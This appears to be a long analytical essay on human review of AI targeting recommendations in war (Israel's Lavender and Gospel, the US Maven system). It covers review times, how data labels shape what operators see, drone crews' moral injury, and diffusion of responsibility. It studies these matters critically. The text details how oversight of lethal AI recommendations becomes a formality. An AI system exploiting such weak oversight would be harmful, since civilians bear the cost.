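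In Abraham's report, the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing personal practice at one stage of the war, but a later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers". One officer's estimate can't establish an average, though 20 seconds may have been typical, since Abraham's sources agreed that the army relied heavily on Lavender in the first weeks.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Washington Post investigation and think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept as part of their rules of engagement. On this view, the army struck doubtful targets because its leaders had agreed to do so, and officers' haste contributed little.

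The Post's findings do not clear the reviewers. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the investigation also found that senior Israeli officers disagreed about whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the focus on AI had weakened the army's intelligence work. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one the remedy starts with the commanders. If they have already accepted that one name in ten will be wrong, an officer has little reason to spend an hour looking for the wrong name.

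### Forty-five seconds instead of two minutes

American sources provide better numbers but weaker evidence of what operators thought. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an officer using the Maven Smart System could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds.

An officer who now spends 45 seconds on a target instead of two minutes may have more or less time to think than before, because some of the two minutes went on other things. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems before Maven put the work into one. Suppose an officer spent 90 of the original 120 seconds opening programs and copying coordinates, which left 30 seconds to think about the target. If Maven removed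 all the copying, the officer would now have 45 seconds to think. If the copying took only 20 seconds, thinking time would have fallen from 100 seconds to 45, even though the hourly rate would be the same as in the first case.

Two minutes was already a short time for a review. Mara had the same deadline when she realized she should wait but couldn't. Comparing software-assisted review with manual review can show that the software made reviews shorter, but not that the manual reviews were long enough.

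How much time a reviewer needs depends on how often the software is wrong. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. At that accuracy, an officer reviewing 80 detections an hour would have 45 seconds for each and would need to catch about 32 wrong labels, or roughly one every two minutes. Maven has improved much since then, and mistaking a truck for a tree is a different error from attacking the wrong truck. Still, faster review is safe only if the software improves at least as quickly as review times shorten.

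*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. This is a hundredfold gain in output per person, but the corps achieved it in exercises that end with live fire at practice targets, where no one had to weigh the death of a real bystander.

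Army leaders hope to go further and have units make 1,000 good decisions an hour. One commander making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. If the 20 people in the cell split them evenly and worked without pausing, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco writes of "firing units" in the plural, so the decisions could be spread over more people than that. She also counts dismissing a target as a decision, so an officer who must reach 1,000 decisions has no reason to prefer approving to rejecting, whereas the Israeli source's unit was judged only by targets produced. Both measures still reward speed. The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, also judged the Maven team by how efficient targeting became.

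An Army officer told C4ISRNET that a single "target pass" with Maven now takes under a minute. Like Bloomberg's figure, this covers only one stage of the work and excludes anything analysts did before the target reached that officer or lawyers and commanders did afterward.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. American forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average, but this average gives almost no information about how long anyone deliberated.

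Many teams work at once. A single team handling all 1,000 targets in turn would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams sharing them equally would have had about 29 minutes per target, and a hundred teams nearly two and a half hours. The number of teams is not public. Several people may also examine the same target one after another, so it can receive more time in total than any one of them spends on it.

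The time of the strike is also a poor guide to the time of the decision. Militaries list fixed targets such as air bases and radar sites long before a war, so an officer could have spent a week in January on a target that a missile hit on the first day of the war. An average can also hide rushed decisions. If planners had spent days on each of 900 of the targets and seconds on each of the other 100, the average would still look reassuring. Anyone investigating a single attack, such as the one that hit a school in Minab, needs the history of that target.

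According to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterward. Processing a target does not necessarily mean that a person approved it. More troubling is her report that, although commanders still make the final decision, the work behind it now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check it is "quietly eroding". This is a reporter's judgment, and she gives no measurement of it, but she is right to focus on the ability to check, because a commander may have half an hour for a target and still be unable to check it if nobody further down the chain had time to.

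### Keeping some inefficiency on purpose

One response is to slow the process down deliberately. The political scientist John Emery makes the ethical argument for this in *Probabilities towards death*. He argues that better technology does not in itself make Western warfare more ethical and can't solve the ethical dilemmas of killing in war. He starts from the principle of due care, the duty to take active steps to spare civilians, even if that puts one's own side at some disadvantage.

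Due care requires someone to ask what else the attacker could do. A program may estimate that a strike will kill four civilians, but the officer still has to ask whether to wait until the civilians leave, use a smaller bomb, or let the target go. Estimating the deaths faster doesn't settle these questions, and if a strike follows as soon as the estimate falls below a limit, nobody has an occasion to ask them. So some of the friction that software removes was useful, and armies should keep or restore it as "meaningful inefficiencies".

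Under the old Israeli procedure, officers had to discuss whether to mark a man as a target and then persuade a lawyer. This was inefficient, but it made someone state the case aloud to a person who could object. Mara's unit might create a similarly useful delay by requiring her to write one sentence on why the man should die tonight rather than next week. She could hardly write it without thinking about the message to his brother.

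Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal "temporal minimum" for the oversight of weapons, which would help make semi-autonomous operation the default and fully autonomous attacks an exception for particular missions. The group also wants Congress to require systems to meet oversight standards before the military buys them, because it believes the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in use. That claim seems too strong for many of the problems described here, since Israel raised and lowered its limits on civilian deaths during the war without having to buy new systems. But it is fair for features such as the menu that gives Mara no way to record a moral objection.

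Officers can wait out a minimum time of two minutes without reading anything, and after a month the wait would be routine. Delay can also kill people when soldiers are under mortar fire or a man with a bomb is ten minutes from a market. Waiting may increase civilian harm if a fighter who is alone on a road now will be at home with his children later. A minimum time therefore makes most sense for targets that will still be there tomorrow. It would have suited the junior militants whom the Israeli army preferred to bomb at home, since by the officers' own account those men were easy to find there and not very important.

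### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of decision support reply that most of the inefficiency was in searching through data, where it protected nobody. According to CSIS, one analyst in 2022 would have needed 85 years to look through a single day's images from one company's satellites. Cukor recalled that his people spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, which suggests that much of the rest could go to judgment. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues that decision support could also speed up ammunition supply and air mission planning, with fewer staff, while maintaining human judgment.

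The reply is right about what is possible, but whether it happens depends on who gets the saved time. The figures for the 18th Airborne Corps are not encouraging. If Cukor's figure applied to the Iraq targeting cell, its 2,000 staff would have spent as much time on analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. The corps now does comparable work with 20 people. Even if all 20 spent all their time on analysis, the total time for it would have fallen by two-thirds.

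This calculation is rough. Cukor was recalling how the work felt, not describing that cell, and many of its 2,000 members probably did no analysis. The software also does some of the analysis now. But the calculation shows how people can spend much less time searching for targets and still give each one less thought. The army has used the time saved to reduce staff, and it hopes to use more of it to make more decisions per hour. Neither use leaves an officer much time to read the whole file.

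Researchers would need to know more than how long operators kept each file open. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* suggests testing whether people can realistically scrutinize a recommendation in the time they have, whether they still notice the software's failures after repeated use, and whether they can override it in practice. To study the moral part of the work, researchers would also need records of the questions operators asked. If officers spend less time searching and more time judging, they should more often request a delay, ask for another look at who is in the building, or reject a correctly identified target. They should also spend longer on doubtful cases than on clear ones, and if every file takes 45 seconds regardless of its contents, the review has become a formality.

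An experiment could separate the effect of the software from that of the workload. Researchers would randomly assign officers to review 30 files an hour by hand, 30 an hour with software, or 80 an hour with software. Each set would include a few files like the one on Mara's man, in which the identification is correct but some detail gives a reason to wait.

If the second group noticed more of these details than the first, the defenders would be right that software can free people to think. If the third group noticed fewer than the second, the damage would come from the quota. The critics would have a case against the software itself only if the second group noticed fewer than the first, given the same number of files and the same amount of time. The 18th Airborne Corps could run a trial like this in its existing exercises, where it tests new versions of Maven on a 90-day development cycle.

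## How screens and data categories stand between the operator and the person targeted

Even an officer with an hour for each file can judge only what the file and the screen contain. Other people have already decided what to collect about a man, what to call it and how to display it. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studies those decisions, mostly in American programs. The engineer Mary Cummings has asked whether the display can make a user feel removed from the harm. Neither studied operators' feelings directly, but other researchers have surveyed drone crews, who kill people they see only on a screen.

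### Hitting a target and choosing one

When officials call a weapon accurate, they usually mean that it hits what they aimed at. A missile can be accurate in this sense and still kill a man who should never have been on the target list. In the 2020 article *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman separates whether a weapon hits its target from whether the target was legitimate.

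Suchman's title alludes to *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 book on how engineers made the case that nuclear missiles would hit their targets. Those missiles were aimed at known military installations, so the hard part was hitting them. In counterterrorism, it is identifying an enemy who wears no uniform. Suchman argues that officials now cite the missile's precision as evidence that the target was chosen correctly, which she calls the reinvention of accuracy.

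She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for American strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau identified 52 as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. It listed the remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters of the dead, as "other". This does not mean that they were innocent, but nobody can say how accurate the strikes were in the sense that matters legally without knowing who most of the dead were.

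Official counting rules can hide mistaken killings. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), Suchman recalls a New York Times report that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under such a rule, most men killed by mistake are counted as combatants, much as dead villagers in Vietnam were counted as Viet Cong.

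### Situational awareness and the label on the truck

In military doctrine, situational awareness is a soldier's grasp of what is happening around him. The standard definition, by Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is perceiving nearby things and events, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Soldiers need this awareness to follow the laws of war, since they can spare civilians only if they can tell them from combatants.

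Suchman objects that this definition assumes the situation already exists and better sensors will reveal it. She thinks the military's own categories help produce what its people see. One of her examples is a presentation by Edwin Tse of the arms company Northrop Grumman, who said that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Cameras and software can't detect every kind of action, but they can detect movement. So analysts look for movement, learn what is normal in an area, and treat departures from it as clues to intent. A man who drives to an unfamiliar house at two in the morning has departed from the pattern, but he looks the same from above whether he is delivering explosives or fetching a midwife.

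Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind today's Maven Smart System, began by training software to label objects in drone video. People first labeled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories. The categories are secret, but press reports mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can show a pickup truck, but whether the truck belongs to the Islamic State depends on who is driving it and why. Suchman asks what in the picture could establish that.

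In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labeled examples that developers treat as correct. Developers use them to train a model and then to grade it, so a model scores well by agreeing with the people who labeled them. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) contrasts this with truths on the ground, meaning what the people who live in a place know about it.

The Israeli army reportedly found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. "Right" here must mean that the person met the army's own definition of a member of an armed group. Suppose, for illustration, that this definition were too broad, and that the law protected one in ten of the men who met it. Then only 81 of every 100 names would be lawful targets, although the software's measured accuracy would still be 90 percent. Checking names against the army's own definition could not reveal the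 true proportion of protected people among those who met it.

Finding out who was killed in a strike requires going to the site and asking people. The journalist Azmat Khan spent five years investigating the sites of American strikes on the Islamic State, and her team analyzed more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian deaths between 2014 and 2018. She found far higher death rates than the military had acknowledged, and local life bore little resemblance to the "pattern of life" in the files. The military had seldom investigated on the ground. If developers train a model on records like these, they cannot use the same records to correct its errors.

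Labels can also make a picture look more certain than it is. At the International Court of Justice, Israel's lawyers presented an aerial photograph of a street in Gaza with labels marking a hospital, a "terrorist" and a grenade launcher. The research group Forensic Architecture concluded that the building marked as the hospital was a residential block outside the hospital grounds. The photograph was a court exhibit chosen to persuade, not a targeting screen. But a viewer who didn't know the street would have had little reason to doubt the hospital label.

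### Could software make fewer mistakes than people?

Robert Work, who set up Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, has a good reply to this kind of criticism. In a speech that Suchman quotes, he cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. Misidentification accounted for half of the cases in which forces hit a noncombatant or another prohibited target, and people made every one of those errors. Work admitted that AI doing better was a hypothesis, but he considered it a moral imperative to find out.

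Suchman calls it a leap of faith to expect software that learns from human categories to rise above them, and her 2020 article concludes that automating the analysis "can only" make matters worse. That conclusion goes too far, because a model that has seen many tripods might catch a simple misidentification, such as taking a tripod for a weapon. Her objection is much stronger when the category itself is in doubt. A model cannot learn from images what makes someone a militant if the people who labeled the images did not know. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a supporter of Maven, conceded a related difficulty in 2017, that terrorism is too rare to supply the enormous amounts of training data the algorithms of the time needed.

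Militaries could help settle the argument by publishing test results, but they mostly don't. *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries release the details needed to judge whether predictions about threats are valid. It points to predictive policing, where journalists have been able to check the predictions. The Markup investigated one such system and found that fewer than 1 percent of its predictions matched reported crimes.

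### A picture the operator cannot inspect

Data comes out of a long chain of translation, from machine-readable signals to improvised systems of classification. In an early 2024 essay on Gospel, Suchman wrote that military planners instead treat data as signs that the world gives off by itself. She wrote that outsiders do not know how anyone validates the data behind such a system, or what assumptions lie behind a category like "persons of interest". She also noted that Israel's public case for the bombing had moved away from precision, quoting a military spokesman who said "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

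An operator with a security clearance knows more than outsiders do, but may not be able to check much more. The software recommended Mara's man partly because he had been in regular contact with known fighters. Phone metadata shows who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. If he was calling those fighters to arrange his way out of the group, each call would have counted toward making him a target. Suchman describes this kind of mistake as confusing a signal with information. The signal is that two phones connected, and its meaning depends on things the phones did not record.

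Mara could guess this if the file listed the calls. If it shows only the word "associate", she would first need to find out how many calls make someone an associate, who decided that the men he called were fighters, and whether they decided that because those men had called other fighters. A contractor or another unit may have the answers, or they may be in a version of the software that has since been replaced. She can do her part conscientiously and still be judging a description whose terms she doesn't fully understand.

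That is a loss of room for judgment, but Suchman does not show that operators also lose the capacity for it or feel less responsible. Her argument is about institutions, and critics who cite her for a claim about soldiers' minds go beyond it. She locates the problem in how the American military classifies people, what it invests in and what it avoids finding out, which she calls "systemic ignorance". She proposes investigative journalism, diplomacy and demilitarization as remedies, and does not suggest training analysts differently. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) moves further from the operator, examining Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023 to see how the military uses funding to enlist university researchers.

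Some of Suchman's sources come nearer to the people doing the work. Jon Lindsay served with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and later wrote about it as a scholar. He found that the unit, which had a mandate to produce targets, used a targeting process that confirmed its existing view of the province and suited its preference for raids. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, extends Suchman's argument in the same direction, writing that converting life into data is "biased towards action". Both describe a tendency of organizations, and an operator could be entirely aware of it and still have to work within it.

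### The moral buffer

Unlike Suchman, who makes no claim about feelings, Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", a layer that separates a person from the harm and lets them feel ethically removed from it. She was writing for designers about decision-support software in particular.

The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described moral disengagement, in which people switch off their self-criticism to do something they would otherwise condemn. Cummings locates the moral buffer in a tool or process that blurs who did what, which may make it easier for a person to disengage. A designer can therefore build a buffer unintentionally, and it can benefit users who aren't looking for an excuse.

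Cummings's oddest example is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cute, cheerful cartoon dog. The planners had weapons, ships, aircraft and troops at their disposal. Cummings thought that such a friendly figure could make them feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She considered the defense that the dog might relieve stress, but answered that making the task more fun was the wrong way to do that.

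Cummings's other main example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates how likely severely ill patients are to survive. Its designers meant doctors to consult it when deciding whether to end life support. Cummings feared that if its estimates kept proving accurate, overworked staff would let them become the default, and a doctor could then think that the computer had turned off life support. This case is closer to AI targeting than the dog example is. A recommendation that makes the decision seem already made is enough to create the buffer, even though the doctor may be standing beside the bed.

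Cummings offers these as possibilities but did not test them. She gives no evidence that any planner felt differently because of the dog. She does cite interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for their errors despite knowing how computers work. But people can assign some blame to a machine and still accept plenty of it themselves.

She relies on Milgram's experiments and on the military psychologist Dave Grossman for the effect of distance. She slightly overstates Milgram's result, because the refusal rate she gives for volunteers who could see the learner comes from the version in which they also had to hold his hand to the shock plate. Grossman argues that resistance to killing falls steadily with range, from hand-to-hand fighting to bombing, and he reports almost no cases of people refusing to fire from far away. But long-range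 weapons usually have crews, whose members can watch one another, so distance is not the only thing that changes along his scale.

Milgram, whom Cummings quotes, said that a bombardier knows his bombs cause suffering but that this knowledge is "divested of affect". Drone crews offer a way to examine whether physical distance causes this detachment, because they may be further from their victims than any bombardier was but can see them much better.

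### What drone crews see

A pilot over a war zone passes quickly, but a drone crew may watch the same piece of ground for days and sometimes months, according to an American radio report (WRVO, 2011). The crew learn someone's routine and see him with his family, and then they may be ordered to shoot. Air Force officials who had studied these crews found a handful of people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) directly linked to combat operations.

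In 2015, The Intercept published secret slides about American drone operations from an anonymous member of the intelligence community. Renic and Schwarz quote this source on analysts who knew a hunted man only as a "selector", such as a phone number or email address. Analysts also condensed a suspect's life into a short summary that they called a baseball card. The source thought the habit of leaving out people's names dehumanized them "before you've even encountered the moral question" of whether killing them was legitimate.

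The selectors were often wrong. Analysts might spend months pursuing an important target, then discover they had been following his mother's phone. A slide on one campaign in northeastern Afghanistan showed that airstrikes killed more than 200 people in about a year, of whom 35 were the intended targets. According to the source, the military recorded unidentified men among the dead as enemies unless evidence later cleared them.

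If distance alone protected people from distress over what they did, drone crews should show few signs of it. Researchers have mostly looked for PTSD, a disorder that can follow exposure to death, injury or serious danger. PTSD rates are available from three studies of American personnel.

The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) summarizes a survey of Air Force operators. In *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed Air Force personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina used the medical records of all enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014 in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (2022).

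| Group | Size | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone operators, 2014 survey | 1,084 | 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD | 10 to 18% of personnel returning from deployment |
| Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed trauma, 2019 survey | 715 | 6.15% met symptom criteria | None given |
| Army drone operators, 2012–2014 records | 2,856 | 3.26% had a diagnosis | 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |

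Most drone operators in these studies did not have PTSD, and they had it less often than the other military personnel they were compared with. In the Army study, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was still 34 percent lower after adjustment for age, time since combat and many other factors.

These rates are weak evidence about moral distancing. Drone operators are in little physical danger, which would lower their rate of PTSD even if they were deeply troubled by every death. Nelson and colleagues mention the theory that operators suffer less because they come to see the work as a video game, but they cannot distinguish that from other explanations using their records, and they call for research into the mechanism. Medical records also omit people who don't seek help. In the 2014 survey, the rate of symptoms was about four times the 1 percent rate in operators' medical records. The Army's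 drone operators were less likely than other soldiers to have taken a screening questionnaire, though the researchers adjusted for that too. Those who took it scored about the same as other soldiers after the researchers adjusted for their backgrounds.

The factors associated with the symptoms are more informative than how common the symptoms are. Chappelle and colleagues found that operators were more likely to meet the criteria if they had been involved in more events in which bystanders died, felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death, or worked long hours. If a crew saw people only as moving shapes, it should not trouble them that some of the shapes were bystanders. Causation could run partly the other way, since people who are already distressed may blame themselves more. But at least some of these operators felt responsible for deaths on the other side of the world.

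Moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done or failed to prevent something one believes is wrong, is closer to the critics' concern than PTSD is. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) analyzed questionnaires from about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. They asked how often respondents had encountered 16 kinds of combat event through a screen, and whether they had seen or done things that violated their own morals, or felt betrayed.

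Events involving noncombatants, and events for which people felt responsible, had the strongest links to moral injury. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders. The presentation doesn't report how many people suffer from moral injury, and a single round of questionnaires can't prove what caused it. The researchers also suspect that people who saw the worst events may be more likely to leave, in which case the survey would have missed some of them.

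These findings are hard to square with the idea that a screen by itself makes killing feel like nothing, because people suffer moral injury only from acts whose moral significance they at least partly grasp. Distress does not necessarily reflect good judgment, though, since a crew member can grieve over a justified strike or feel nothing after refusing an unjustified one.

### Closer on video, further away on a list

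The crews and the anonymous source can both be right because they are describing different views of the same person. A crew watching a house sees a man carry water, greet a neighbor and pick up his daughter, while an analyst tracking his phone sees a code and a location. Both may be thousands of miles from him, but they differ in how much of his life they see and for how long.

In Kelman's terms, video can restore some of the identity and community that a victim loses when people see him as a member of a category, while a selector leaves out both. Bauman was probably wrong to treat nearness as one thing, because an organization can clearly show an operator a victim who is far away, or reduce a victim in the operator's own city to a number.

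The jobs do overlap. A slide that The Intercept obtained showed how a watchlist appeared on the terminals of people conducting drone operations, with codes for phones and SIM cards linked to named individuals. A crew might therefore see the video and the label at once. Some analysts have suffered too. Tennies, writing in an Air Force journal, cites a 2014 study in which about 20 percent of the service's intelligence analysts had symptoms of distress, a higher share than among colleagues in the same organization who did other work. Many of these analysts study drone video, so the figure does not isolate the effect of working with lists and scores.

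Video does not always make operators feel closer to the people they might target. In February 2010, American forces attacked a group of vehicles that a drone crew had been watching in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killing 23 unarmed civilians. The geographer Derek Gregory, whom Suchman quotes, argues that the video feed made the distant crew feel close to American troops on the ground, while the Afghans on the same screen remained foreign to them. Sound probably made this worse, because the crew could hear other Americans over the radio but not the people in the vehicles. An operator who is watching to protect fellow troops may see every ambiguous movement as a threat.

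An airstrike near Kunduz the year before went ahead after people on the ground were labeled hostile, although the video conflicted with that label. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, and a crowd gathered when the trucks got stuck on a sandbank. The German officer in charge, Colonel Georg Klein, had watched grainy video from an American bomber until it left to refuel. To get more aircraft, he declared that troops were in contact with the enemy, although no troops were there. The American pilots who arrived could see the crowd and kept asking questions, but a German controller told them that "we've got the intel information that everybody down there is hostile". They bombed the crowd, killing more than 100 people, most of them probably civilians.

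Suchman takes this account from the scholar Christiane Wilke and uses it to argue that better images would not have helped, because the officers' assumptions shaped how they read the images. That seems right about Klein. But the pilots' questions suggest that seeing people improved their judgment, though not enough, because someone with more authority had already put everyone on the sandbank into one category. No AI was involved, but an AI targeting system could label people "hostile" much more often, with no person on the radio for anyone to question.

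### What the people who review AI targets see

People who work with AI targeting systems do not all see the same thing. Those who search for objects in Maven see live video with a box around each thing the software has detected. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, said that the box and its map coordinates were "really increasing situational awareness". The box helps an analyst find a truck in a wide landscape, but it could also lead the analyst to look at the truck and miss the children beside it, especially if the software has no category for what they are doing. Newer versions add a conversational interface based on a large language model, so an officer may read a summary of the evidence without watching any video.

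Lavender's reviewers reportedly worked from scores and lists of names, which are much closer to the analyst's selector. Even when a file contained more, an officer who checked only whether the target was male would not have learned how he lived. Gospel's output is further removed from the individual because it proposes buildings, and the people inside appear as an estimate of how many will die.

The Israeli tracking tool Where's Daddy shows how a data alert differs from video. A crew watching on video would see a targeted man arrive home, and perhaps his children running out to meet him, which some of the crew might take as a reason to wait. According to press reports, the tool turned such an arrival into an alert that the man was now available to strike. Both convey that he is at home with his family, but only the video makes that hard to ignore.

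Lists and scores leave out most of what appears to trouble drone crews, so evidence from those crews is no reason for reassurance about the people who review AI targets. It doesn't show that the software is to blame either, since armies kept target lists long before Lavender, and the selectors on The Intercept's slides date from 2011 to 2013. Moral distancing depends on what a system shows and how long people look at it, and commanders can change both. Mara's unit could put the message to the man's brother at the top of his file, show her ten minutes of video of the house, and require her to watch the strike.

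If the drone studies are a guide, an operator who sees bystanders more clearly and feels more responsible is probably at greater risk of moral injury. An army that wants operators to notice whom they are killing should expect more of them to need care. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that support from leaders was associated with less sense of betrayal. It sometimes also weakened the link between moral injury and events involving noncombatants, though the pattern was not simple. A unit leader who treats a request to wait as good work rather than a delay may help both the operator's judgment and her health.

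Research on the mental health of remote personnel is still thin and mostly concerns drone crews. Colon Rivera and colleagues write that moral injury is poorly understood even in these crews, because most studies have followed troops in the field. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, from an American association for special operations personnel, reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a study of PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety among drone operators and the intelligence professionals who support them. The intelligence group may include some people who review AI recommendations, but they will be hard to identify in the results unless the researchers record who worked from video and who worked from lists. A low rate of distress among the list reviewers would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that judging well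 makes their work easier to live with, or that they never saw enough of anyone to be troubled.

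## How divided work weakens the sense of responsibility

An operator can watch a man on video for an hour and still feel that someone else killed him. Mara had good reason to approve a strike, and as she drives home she thinks, correctly, that the software found the man and a pilot killed him. Bauman expected divided work to weaken people's sense of responsibility in this way, and psychologists at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have tried to measure the effect in cadets playing drone operators.

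### Many hands

Many people have contributed to the file before Mara opens it. Data labelers marked the examples from which the software learned what a fighter looks like. Developers decided how to turn phone records and camera sightings into a score, and a commander chose the score at which a man becomes a target. After Mara, a lawyer checks that the file meets the rules, another commander orders the strike, and a pilot fires the missile.

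All of them can defend themselves truthfully. The labelers never saw this man. The developers did not choose the war. The lawyer took the facts from Mara, who took them from the software, and the commander relied on both. The pilot never saw the file. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, and armies had the problem long before AI. Targeting software adds people who finished their part years earlier, often at a private company, and whom an analyst can't phone with a question. It also adds a step that no person took, since nobody decided that this man should score seven out of ten, and this brings the arrangement closer to what Arendt called rule by nobody.

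The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to count only a person's share of what a group produces together. On this view, six people who contribute to a strike do not each bear just a sixth of the responsibility. If the strike could not have happened without each of them, each made the difference between the man living and dying. Ignorance or powerlessness can reduce a contributor's responsibility, but having colleagues does not. A pilot who could not have known about the message to the brother has a good excuse, but Mara read it, and the fact that a lawyer also signed does not excuse her.

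People may still feel less responsible in a group, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. A targeting team does act, unlike the students who did not help, but its members can fail to object for a similar reason. The lawyer may assume Mara would have mentioned anything troubling, and Mara may assume the lawyer would have caught it. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, add that splitting an operation along a chain of command can weaken people's inhibitions against harming others.

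Some people may even seek out a machine to share responsibility with. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less. Generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish people, apparently because they found it harder to keep the money when the decision was theirs alone. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who did may already have been planning to give less, and keeping money is very different from killing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most conscientious officers will rely on software the least.

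Blame can also fall on one person instead of spreading. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' errors. *Who is controlling whom?*, an article on human control of AI in security, similarly warns that people who keep the final decision could become "moral scapegoats" for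 the AI's mistakes.

Diffusion and the crumple zone can both follow the same strike, because diffusion affects how responsible people feel and the crumple zone concerns whom others blame. Mara might feel that she did very little and then learn that hers is the only name in the log. An army may find this convenient, because reprimanding one analyst is easier than changing the system. Analysts who expect to be blamed may check targets more carefully, or they may only take more care to record that they followed procedure.

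### Measuring agency with a tone

People know what they ought to say when asked how responsible they feel, so psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people deliberately press a key that causes a tone, the time between the press and the tone seems shorter to them than when the movement is involuntary, such as when magnetic stimulation of the brain moves the finger.

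In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. Suppose the real delay is always 500 milliseconds. If she estimates 350 after choosing freely and 450 after following an order, the researchers infer that she felt less like the author of the keypress she was ordered to make.

The measure captures only the sense of agency, which is a small part of the critics' concern. A soldier could feel fully in control of a killing and not care about it. Participants also judge the delay before a tone, which is a poor stand-in for a death that an analyst may never see. Minutes or hours pass between Mara's approval and the missile, far too long for the effect to operate in the same way.

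Earlier studies gave some reason to expect that automation would weaken binding. In a 2012 flight simulation by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, participants' sense of agency fell as the level of automation rose. Another study that year found that people could receive some computer assistance with pointing and clicking without losing their sense of control. Neither task involved a moral choice.

### Belgian cadets with an AI adviser

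In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) built a moral version of the task and tested it on 31 cadets at the academy. The cadets were in their third or fourth year and knew the basics of the laws of war. Each cadet saw a grid of 2,500 squares representing a radar display. A hundred gray squares each stood for ten allied soldiers, and on two-thirds of the trials a white square marked an enemy.

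If a cadet left an enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack killed the enemy but could also kill allies nearby. In the trials that the researchers called moral, an attack put 10, 20 or 30 allies at a 10 to 50 percent risk of death, depending on their distance. Holding fire would save more lives on average when 20 allies faced a 40 percent risk, because attacking would kill eight, but attacking was better when ten allies faced a 20 percent risk, because it would kill only two. The other trials had either no enemy or no ally close enough to be hurt.

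Every cadet worked with three levels of help. At the lowest level, clicking on the enemy showed which allies were in range. The next level added a colored scale of the risk. At the highest level, the system recommended attacking or not attacking, whichever had the lower expected loss. After each decision, the cadets heard a tone and estimated the delay between the two. At the end of each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

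| Help from the system | Average rating of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Range display only | 84 |
| Range display and risk scale | 72 |
| Range display and recommendation | 59 |

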